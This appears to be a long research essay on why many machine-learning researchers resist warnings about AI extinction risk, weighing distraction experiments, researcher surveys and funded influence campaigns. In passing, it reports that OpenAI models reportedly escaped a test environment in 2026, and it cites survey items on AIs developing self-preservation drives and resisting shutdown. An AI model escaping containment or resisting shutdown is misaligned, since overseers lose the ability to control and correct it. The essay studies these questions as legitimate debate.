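The distraction argument also appeals to some companies. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out more immediate problems. Dismissing extinction talk can evidently help AI companies, even if such talk also helps them by making their products sound powerful.

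### What a gentler tone could have answered

The critics complain about attention, about power and money, and about the neglect of their own expertise, and each complaint needs a different reply.

Tone makes little difference to how much attention extinction takes up, since a calm briefing can take as much of a minister's time as a frantic one. A more modest request might have helped, though. Richards said he would have been on board had the Center for AI Safety written "Extinction from AI is something that researchers need to consider". But that wording softens the claim as well as the tone, and advocates who think extinction belongs alongside nuclear war would have had to give up their main point to get his support.

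A softer tone does even less to address objections about power and money. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the pause letter promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. PC Gamer reported that the institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which gave about €3.5 million. Alex Hanna and Bender complained in Scientific American that too much AI research comes from company labs, or from academics who receive disproportionate industry funding. *AI Harms Are Already Here*, from the research institute Data & Society, argued that the industry should not set the values for these systems, and that governments should regulate the harms the systems already cause.

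Bristow and colleagues explain that extinction talk can help companies attract staff and investors, and can let them appear to favour regulation while avoiding rules on products that nobody expects to cause extinction. Advocates could respond by disclosing who funds them and supporting strict rules on products already in use. Some critics also want advocates to admit that extinction talk helps the companies, whether or not the danger is real.

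Courtesy could have done more to answer the complaint about expertise than any of the other complaints. Bender pointed out in March 2023 that she and her colleagues had written a paper about the dangers of large language models in late 2020. Fortune noted that the paper contributed to Google's decision to fire Gebru, then co-head of its AI ethics team. Now an open letter was using the paper to support a warning that Bender and her colleagues rejected. According to Bristow and colleagues, some people in AI safety had also dismissed ethics researchers' concerns as "pet issues", and some had gloated over their own press coverage.

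The organisers could have consulted the four authors before citing them, or invited them to help write the letter. Richards and colleagues noticed that leaders in AI ethics were conspicuously missing from the signatories of both the pause letter and the one-sentence statement. Consultation would not have reversed the loss of Gebru's job, which extinction advocates did not cause. But if outreach did cause hostility in AI ethics, the most plausible reason is that people who saw themselves as the experts were cited but not consulted.

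### Experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans that June.

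In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, one group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate risks, such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across subjects.

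Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely it was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it. Because this question might mix up likelihood and impact, Hoes and Gilardi asked in the second experiment how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment included all three measures.

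The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on ratings. A positive number means a higher rating. The P values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
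| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
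| Immediate risks: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people take extinction more seriously but did not reliably reduce their concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read them rated AI as more capable of causing present harms. In the third, people rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

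One result does favour the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with an adjusted P value just above the usual threshold for significance. The third experiment did not repeat this. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, which is small and could easily be due to chance. The experiments therefore found no consistent fall in concern, which is a slightly weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests.

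On the safety side, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treated the result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. Sympathy for the safety side can't explain the finding, since Hoes mocked "sci-fi doom" when announcing it.

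The experiments leave much of Richards's argument untested. A survey respondent can give both bias and extinction high ratings, but foundations have limited money and legislatures have limited time, so spending more on one leaves less for the other. The participants were also members of the public, not the ML researchers, funders and legislators who decide what to study, fund and regulate.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still describes the distraction claim as contested. The review interprets Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against simple distraction in individuals, but one that leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It contrasts that result with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms harder to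 see.

### Grants, laws and searches

The evidence about institutions is much rougher. In December 2023 an AI governance researcher, writing for an audience of effective altruists, collected figures on policy, funding and public interest. The researcher, who disclosed being closer to the extinction camp than to the present-harms camp, concluded that extinction talk had probably not drawn attention away from present harms so far.

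President Biden's executive order on AI, from October 2023, supports that conclusion. It came after months of publicity about extinction, but dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had also warned that talk of extinction was a distraction, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and other present harms.

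Britain's AI Safety Summit that November fits the critics' claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness together. The organisers said other international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with current harms. Critics could reasonably reply that this was how those harms lost their place on the agenda.

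Funders kept supporting AI ethics. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years and DAIR $1 million over three years. In August 2023, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years and DAIR $1.1 million over two years. That November, ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

The researcher also used Google searches to estimate how interest in extinction affected interest in other subjects. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), searches for Emily Bender rose by about 0.4. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3, but people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by about 0.1. The researcher admitted that the model probably missed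 other influences on searches.

ChatGPT had made people more interested in AI generally, so concern about present harms might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. The two sides may also mean different things by distraction. Suppose a government spends $10 million on present harms and nothing on extinction, then the next year spends $20 million on present harms and $30 million on extinction. Spending on present harms has doubled, but its share of the total has fallen from 100% to 40%.

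*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises, including whether extinction talk made politicians focus on future AI, and whether such a focus would draw them away from current harms. It concludes that the argument is largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns had held up and in some cases grown. That is fair for the total amount of attention, but it doesn't rule out that current harms received a smaller share, or that legislators would have passed additional laws if they had heard only about bias in 2023.

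### Attempts at common ground

Researchers could end the competition by no longer treating the two kinds of risk as separate. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests that existing kinds of AI could make extinction more likely by worsening dangers from other sources, even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes that the field draw no sharp line between catastrophic harms and others. Research on either would then count as AI safety research.

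The two camps have cooperated in practice to some extent. In 2023 Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed the same statement about AI harms, as VentureBeat reported in *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. Alondra Nelson, who had recently left the Biden administration, said at the time that a working group she belonged to considered both present harms and uncertain future hazards urgent. The three Mila researchers suggested that the two camps jointly petition politicians for interpretable AI, audits of AI systems, and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

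Bristow and colleagues recommend giving different government departments responsibility for different risks so that people wouldn't have to agree on how to rank them, though someone would still have to divide the budget. They also encourage people to say publicly when they agree with the other side. For instance, some safety researchers have urged colleagues to stop quoting their "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and some ethics researchers have acknowledged that not all the excitement about AI is empty.

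Some people reject such bridge-building, or deny that there is value on both sides. Bristow and colleagues believe this is a minority view, but they withheld the references for it because the subject was sensitive, so readers can't check how fairly they describe it. They do quote Bender, who says elites focus on extinction because they are unlikely to suffer harm from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first". Someone who believes this would see compromise as giving half the agenda to people who already have more money and influence.

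Much of the argument about distraction depends on how likely extinction is, which a joint petition also can't settle. A 10% chance within a few decades would justify a good deal of a minister's time, even if other work got less of it, while a chance close to zero would justify almost none. Richards thought AI in 2023 was where climate science had been in the 1970s, before the data were clear. He told his interviewer that if it came to look more like climate science around 2000, he would make AI safety a priority.

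## The view that researchers reject the claims, not the manner

Richards said what evidence would change his mind, and many other sceptical ML researchers also describe their position as a judgement about evidence. They think the claim that AI could kill everyone is false, or at least unsupported, however tactfully it is made. On this account, outreach gave people who already disagreed a reason to speak up but did not create new opponents.

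Disagreement with the claims can turn into hostility even if the advocates are never rude. Researchers may lose patience with a claim they consider baseless if they keep hearing it, often from people who have never built an ML system, and especially once newspapers and government ministers take it seriously.

### What researchers thought worried people had misunderstood

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, recorded these objections early in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The survey asked ML researchers how far people's concerns about future risks came from misunderstanding AI research. Of the 118 who answered, 74 described the misunderstandings they considered most important. According to Grace (2017), who helped run the survey, respondents mostly thought the concerns rested largely on misunderstandings.

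Thirteen people said that people worried about AI underestimated how far away AGI was at the current rate of progress. Ten said that the worriers overestimated what AI could already do, and nine said that the worriers underestimated the distance to systems that could handle open-ended tasks. Eleven rejected the idea that AI would control people or come into conflict with them. Seven blamed fiction and five blamed poor reporting. Two, by contrast, thought the worriers put powerful AI too far in the future.

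Grace suspected that the three complaints about distance expressed a single view. In this view, AI looks impressive in the few examples people see, but those examples are a large share of everything it can do, and it often fails on slight variations of them. Someone also has to specify each problem very precisely. Even a machine that could live successfully as a rat seemed wildly ambitious to the researchers.

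She took this as fair criticism of people like herself, and tentatively concluded that general AI was further off than she had thought. But she suspected that the researchers had misread the people they were correcting. Her impression was that AI researchers often assume nobody should worry about a danger decades before it is likely to arrive, so when they meet someone who is worried, they infer that this person expects dangerous AI soon. They may then lecture an advocate about the limits of today's robots, even if that advocate thinks the danger is 40 years away but deserves preparation now.

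The researchers gave these answers about seven years before the pause letter, so the campaigns of 2023 cannot have caused their objections. But they gave them after the Puerto Rico conference and the publicity about Musk and Hawking, so the survey can't show what researchers thought before any outreach. It was also poorly suited to detecting resentment, because its questions were about what people worried about AI had got wrong, not how they had behaved. The respondents were far from contemptuous, since two-thirds considered the problem described in Stuart Russell's version of the argument at least moderately important.

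Gates's 97 interviews are a better check on whether manner matters, because one friendly interviewer put much the same two arguments to nearly everyone. The first argument was about systems straying from their designers' intentions. At some point 55 people called it valid, and 40 never did. Those who rejected it said, among other things, that testing would catch such problems before release, or that engineers would not give a system a badly chosen objective.

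Their answers also varied by field. The argument failed to convince 57% of the computer vision researchers but only 30% of those in reinforcement learning, who train systems to pursue a reward and so have more chances to see a system earn it in an unintended way. Among people working on safety, fairness, privacy and similar subjects, the figure was 18%. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and one person did most of the coding, so the exact percentages mean little. But if researchers were judging the argument by what they knew, their answers would probably differ by field, and the interviewer's manner doesn't easily explain that difference.

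### Distrust of long arguments without data

Some researchers object to the whole way of reasoning behind the argument for extinction risk from AI more than to any one step in it. Suppose, for illustration, that the argument has six steps, and that each has an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The conclusion then has about a 26% chance of being true (0.8 to the sixth power). If each step has a 50% chance, the conclusion's chance falls below 2%. Someone used to checking ideas against data may doubt that anyone can estimate the steps well enough to tell 80% from 50%, and may also suspect that the list of steps is wrong.

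A participant in one online debate about ML researchers' attitudes called this disposition "conservative epistemology". Such researchers doubt "the power of abstract theoretical arguments to deliver strong conclusions" without directly relevant data. The participant thought many of them had never seriously considered extinction a possible outcome. They will give a probability if surveyed, but it may not reflect a settled belief.

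The field's history gives researchers some reason for this caution. In its presidential panel's report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, describes several "winters" that followed over-promising about AI (AAAI, 2025). Even many ML researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for their own work and stressed its statistical rigour. They learned not to speculate about the future, and left that to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. The argument about extinction then met what the report calls the academic community's "general aversion to futuristic speculation". This explanation is not just an excuse made by sceptics, because Stuart Russell, who has warned about AI for years, co-chaired the chapter that gives it.

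Advocates reply that caution about predictions is different from caution about decisions. A cautious accountant planning a toll bridge assumes that half the expected number of cars will use it, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected number. A researcher who won't predict disaster without strong evidence is being cautious like the accountant. Advocates want AI developers to be cautious like the engineer, and would consider even a 26% chance of extinction an emergency. Sceptics can answer that engineers know how much a lorry weighs, but nobody has comparable measurements for a superintelligence.

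Distrust of abstraction may also explain why Hobbhahn did better when he began with a technical problem. Such a problem comes with evidence, and a talk about superintelligence might have failed even if it had been just as calm.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field tried to find out which beliefs divide sceptics from worriers. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. People with strong opinions about AI safety, for or against, may have been more likely to reply.

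Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives the share who agreed with each statement before reading anything, and the average rating in each group.

| Statement, slightly reworded | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
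|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have a welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing kinds of ML can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools with no goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
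| We can always switch off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that people who expected AIs to remain tools were more likely to think that someone could always switch them off and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. On the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced systems will develop drives of their own and researchers should worry about catastrophe. Respondents' views also varied with whether they wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon rated the statement that someone could always switch AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted AGI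 rated it 1.8.

These clusters support the idea that the disagreement is about what AI is. To someone who thinks of AI as a tool, a warning that it may resist shutdown will sound like a basic mistake, whoever delivers it. But the clusters are made of statements, and Field does not show that the respondents themselves fall into two groups. They could equally be spread between the two views, and several averages close to 3 suggest that many were in the middle.

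Field took the statements from the most common objections in 42 of Gates's interviews. None of the statements mentions the advocates' behaviour, so the survey can't be used to compare how much manner and substance matter.

Its reading experiment comes closer to doing so. Each respondent rated the statements before and after reading one of four passages, assigned at random. One was a sober summary of the problem by Stuart Russell. Another was from Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning largely about other technologies. The third was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional account of the near future. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article about preventing the malicious use of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

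Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the change was not statistically significant, either overall or for any single passage. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing. If manner were decisive, Aschenbrenner's dramatic passage should have done noticeably worse than Russell's sober one, but the experiment found no such difference in how far beliefs moved.

That only weakly supports the technical view. Just 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per passage if the groups were equal, and an experiment that small could easily miss a modest effect. The 24 who dropped out may also have included the most irritated participants.

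Some of the readers' comments were scathing. One dismissed a passage as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another said that nobody with a scientific brain would extrapolate from a graph in that way. Both objected to the quality of the evidence and were plainly annoyed, and readers like them may consider bad reasoning rude in itself.

### Whether sceptics have met the arguments

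The survey respondents who were least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety. Field concludes that many sceptics may never have encountered the arguments, rather than having rejected them, which would undercut the technical view. Field's main example is "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival.

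The paper's abstract overstates how unfamiliar experts were with instrumental convergence. It reports that 21% "had heard of" it, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 16% knew a little, and the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it. So at least 37% had heard of it, and the true figure could be much higher.

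Researchers can also be familiar with an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents knew little or nothing about the term "instrumental convergence", yet 51% expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation, which is much the same idea. Experts can be unfamiliar with terms from their own field too, as 41% of the sample were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning.

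Familiarity and concern are weakly linked. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, which means that variation in one answer is associated with about 5% of the variation in the other.

A handful of safety researchers may account for a good part of even that. Field recruited most of them through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Their nine average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. About 23 respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, so if all seven safety researchers were among them, they made up nearly a third of that group. They know the vocabulary because they work on AI risk, so their answers are not evidence of what an ordinary ML researcher would conclude after learning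 it.

Even if the link holds among everyone else, the causation could run in either direction. Researchers may be unconcerned because nobody has explained the arguments to them. Gates's interviews give this some support. Of the 55 people who accepted the first argument, 30 had never heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, and they found the argument reasonable as soon as someone explained it.

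Researchers may also ignore the arguments because they are unconcerned. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to learn the terms used to discuss controlling it. Hobbhahn's impression was that academics took him seriously if they already expected AI to transform the world soon. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name extinction or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%).

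A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations, and both probably apply to some people. The second seems the better account of sceptics in 2025. By then extinction had been in the news for two years, and two-thirds of Field's respondents knew at least a little about the alignment problem. Field's readings also presented the arguments to people without measurably changing their minds. If the second explanation is right, explaining the terms more patiently won't address many sceptics' objections.

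### Objections that AI progress has overtaken

If researchers reject warnings because of what AI can't do, they should reconsider when AI does it. The median survey respondent in 2016 gave AI an even chance of routinely proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 50 years, and a 10% chance within ten. Ten years later, AI had settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and people were giving AI systems day-long programming jobs in ordinary language. The complaints that AI manages only a few showpiece tasks, fails on slight variations and needs a precisely specified problem are out of date as general descriptions of the field. Of these objections, only the comparison with a rat still has some merit, because a rat also has to get around in the physical world.

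Doubts about AI's future have lasted longer than doubts about its present abilities. In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. TechSpot treated this as a finding about all 475 people surveyed, two-thirds of whom were academics, according to The Decoder. But respondents chose which parts of the survey to answer. Only 36% answered the questions for *AI Perception vs. Reality* (2025), a chapter that the roboticist Rodney Brooks chaired for the AAAI report, so the 76% figure may also be based on far fewer than 475 people.

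Progress since then has badly weakened this objection but not quite refuted it. Systems descended from those of 2025 kept improving, contrary to predictions that they would soon stall. But developers had also added methods other than scaling, and people disagree about what would count as AGI or as a new approach. The objection was never a good reason to dismiss extinction risk, because a new approach might be just as dangerous and might arrive quickly. Stuart Russell, for example, has criticised the vast investment in scaling while continuing to warn about the danger.

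AI progress has also weakened the case that AIs will remain tools that anyone can switch off. Companies now sell systems that plan and act for long periods with little supervision, and the OpenAI models that reportedly escaped a test environment in 2026 did not behave much like tools. That incident does not show that an AI could stop people from shutting it down. It is still defensible to believe that people will always be able to shut AIs down, and that ordinary testing will catch the worst problems in time.

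Some of the older warnings also look less convincing now. Advocates used to stress that nobody can write down what people want in a form a machine could follow. AAAI notes in its report that even five years earlier, most AI researchers would have laughed at guiding a leading system with plain English sentences about acting peacefully and wisely. Developers now do this, though AAAI calls such methods extremely brittle. A sceptic could fairly say that both sides have had to revise their arguments.

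Hostility does not seem to have fallen as the objections failed. The evidence is anecdotal because nobody has measured hostility over the decade, but it was easy to find in September 2026, when people in AI attacked Coxon personally. Progress in AI did persuade some researchers. Bengio changed his mind after ChatGPT, and by 2025, according to AAAI, a good number of leading academics had broken with the old norm and signed statements such as the pause letter. Others kept their conclusion but argued less that powerful AI was far off and more that people would be able to control it.

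Researchers who change their reasons for rejecting the claims may still be honest. They may have had several objections from the start and stated the strongest one first, and a capable machine alone wouldn't show that everyone will die. But people who settled on a conclusion for other reasons also change the reasons they give, and we can tell the difference only when someone has said in advance what would change their mind, as Richards did.

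Technical disagreement is also a poor explanation for hostility because most people who disagree are not hostile. In Field's survey, 43% thought that people overstate catastrophic risks, but only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, so at least 26% held the first opinion without the second. The Decoder reports that 70% of respondents in the AAAI survey opposed halting research until safety mechanisms exist, but O'Donovan and colleagues cite the same survey as finding that 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI. Many researchers who reject the forecast or the remedy evidently still want someone to work on the problem.

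## The view that money and organised opposition drive the hostility

Sceptics who keep a conclusion after their reasons for it have failed may do so because they gain from it, or because they listen to people who do. ML researchers' pay and standing depend on AI development continuing. Some of their freedom to publish is also at stake, since a law that held developers responsible for what others did with a released model could make a lab afraid to release one. Companies and investors have far more to lose, and on this view they pay people to spread contempt for anyone who warns about AI. If this view is right, changing the style of outreach would do little to reduce the hostility, because even a polite argument for a pause threatens someone's income.

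This view combines two claims that need different evidence. Self-interest could bias researchers even if nobody pays them to attack anyone, as Bengio believes it once biased him. A paid campaign could make hostility look more common than it is without changing any researcher's mind. Mowshowitz blamed powerful economic interests for the backlash but had no data, though investigators have since collected some.

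### Who amplified the attacks of September 2026

Attacks on people who warn about AI surged after Coxon's resignation. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston tried to find out who was responsible. Using keyword searches and AI tools, Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts on Twitter (now X), identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linked AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised METR, or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. Versions of these attacks had long existed, but each spiked immediately after the resignation.

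Johnston attributes the wave largely to an overlapping network of accounts tied to the AI industry, the White House and political operatives. He names two industry-affiliated political groups, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and a third group, Alliance for the Future, that does not disclose its donors. He also names the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which pays for some of this advocacy, and the podcast All-In. The White House shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

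Johnston's evidence is strongest on who posted what, since the posts are public. The funding link between Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future is also solid, because official filings record donations from the firm's founders. Other links are vaguer, such as All-In's "ties" to the White House and Innovation Council Action, and he himself calls some commentators' connections to the industry uncertain.

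The timing is weak evidence of coordination. Coxon's posts had 173 million views, and Dario Amodei published an essay on slowing AI development at around the same time. People reacting independently to this news would produce much the same spike as an organised campaign. Johnston also found heavy posting by critics with no known industry ties, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and by a few people on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismiss safety fears as industry hype. Searching for attacks and then examining the busiest attackers is a good way to find a campaign, but not to estimate what share of all critics belong to one.

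The attacks on METR support the idea that style matters little, since METR's technical evaluations are close to the sober approach Hobbhahn recommended.

Johnston is himself a campaigner who directs the Midas Project, a watchdog linked to Model Republic, which published his account. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, he discussed OpenAI's subpoena to his group and the use of animal rights watchdogs' tactics against AI companies. His role is a reason for caution about his judgement that industry figures were behind the wave "to a large extent", but anyone can check the posts. He acknowledges that many well-funded groups are also promoting warnings about AI and deserve scepticism too.

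### Evidence of payment

Philip Dowdell's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published by Model Republic in November 2026, provides better evidence of payment. Dowdell found that more than 80 influencers on X had posted links that passed through a tracking address. He connected the address to Urban Legend, a marketing firm whose terms promise creators a fee for each click or other response. At least two dozen of the firm's apparent campaigns concerned AI. Some of the articles they promoted attacked "AI doomers", and only three took a cautious view of the technology.

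The links make it very likely that Urban Legend paid for the posts, but they seldom show who paid Urban Legend, which declined to comment. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI, a non-profit offshoot of Leading the Future. Some posts expressed contempt for people who fear extinction, but the most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke" and that selling Nvidia's chips to China was good policy.

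According to the publication Obsolete, Johnston also caught Build American AI paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge, and that it had ended the relationship. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes reporting by Wired that marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's message about competition with China. The group also boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to sign them up, or about a dollar each.

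### The political committees

Much larger sums went into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if it does not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and favours light regulation under a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Other large donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

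Build American AI, which launched in 2025, does not have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). By August 2026 it had about $50 million in cash, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Innovation Council Action planned to spend over $100 million supporting Republicans, as Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported.

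Supporters of regulation built their own network, Public First. Anthropic, a major backer, gave it $20 million, according to Pixel Envy. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic has given millions to a non-profit associated with the network on the condition that none of it goes to elections, and that Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, using official records, puts the two networks' total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost the June 2026 primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Across the election cycle, AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on races for 68 seats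 in Congress.

This spending proves that rich opponents of regulation are organised. It is much weaker evidence that they drive contempt for people who warn about AI, since most of the money went on helping or defeating candidates. The spending also seems to have changed few minds. Shortly before the November election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and observers told him that the committees had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future's affiliates then spent $4.8 million on a losing Senate candidate in South Carolina.

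### The claim that safety concern is the funded campaign

Opponents of AI safety, in turn, say that money and organised campaigning drive concern about AI. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, blamed "propaganda money" for public fear of AI, and Fortune (2025) explained that this money came largely from effective altruists. One of the main proponents of this claim is Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied how effective altruists promote concern about AI. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, published in early 2024, she said that "EA's reputation is deteriorating, and backlash is coming," and that more and more people were reconsidering whether the movement should set the agenda for the AI industry and its regulation.

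Her comments were about a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, which had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. The funding is undisputed but does not by itself show that the survey was biased. Some critics also found fault with the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part because many of the questions were written from a "doomer" perspective, and some told respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, an ML researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen. These objections do not depend on who paid for the survey. Katja Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against her own side, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more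 than people thought.

Other versions of the claim rely on looser connections. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) portrays METR as part of a partisan class of experts trying to gain control over technology. It cites the METR chief executive's support for open borders and METR's work with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its funding from the US government. Neither fact shows that anyone paid METR to reach a conclusion. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* says that effective altruists set up Humans First, a group that campaigns against AI on the American right, and disguised it as a popular movement. The Dossier is the newsletter of Jordan Schachtel, who is also senior policy adviser to Innovation Council Action. His position, like Johnston's, is a reason to check the claim but not to reject it.

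There is some evidence of paid messages on the safety side too. Huxiu's Chinese article *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI", 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute put $8 million into advertising in key states. In some of the advertisements, mothers talked about their children's suicides to argue for regulating AI. The article also relays the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's account that a lobbying group offered her a high fee to warn that AI was about to destroy humanity. She said the script specified which papers to cite and how frightened to look. She refused, and the group did not tell her who was paying.

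Both camps have spent heavily and recruited ordinary-looking people to carry their messages. The evidence of undisclosed payment is stronger against the industry's allies, because it includes tracking links and Leading the Future's own statement about its vendor, while the offer to Hossenfelder is known only from her own account. That may be partly because the Midas Project investigates AI companies and not their critics. Payment doesn't prove that the recipient is insincere, since investors and effective altruists both tend to fund people who already agree with them.

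### Company researchers and academics

Paid campaigns can explain why the same attacks appeared in so many places and why so many accounts promoted the same articles. They can also explain some of the timing, since opponents of regulation have the most reason to spend when laws look likely. But the people in these investigations are mostly investors, political operatives and influencers. None of the investigations shows that ML researchers read the posts or that the posts changed their opinion of AI safety.

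Many researchers had also objected long before the money arrived. The complaints in the 2016 survey came nine years before Leading the Future existed, and Dietterich and van Erven objected more than a year before it did. Some organised opposition came earlier, including lobbying in 2024 against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, but still too late to explain the first objections.

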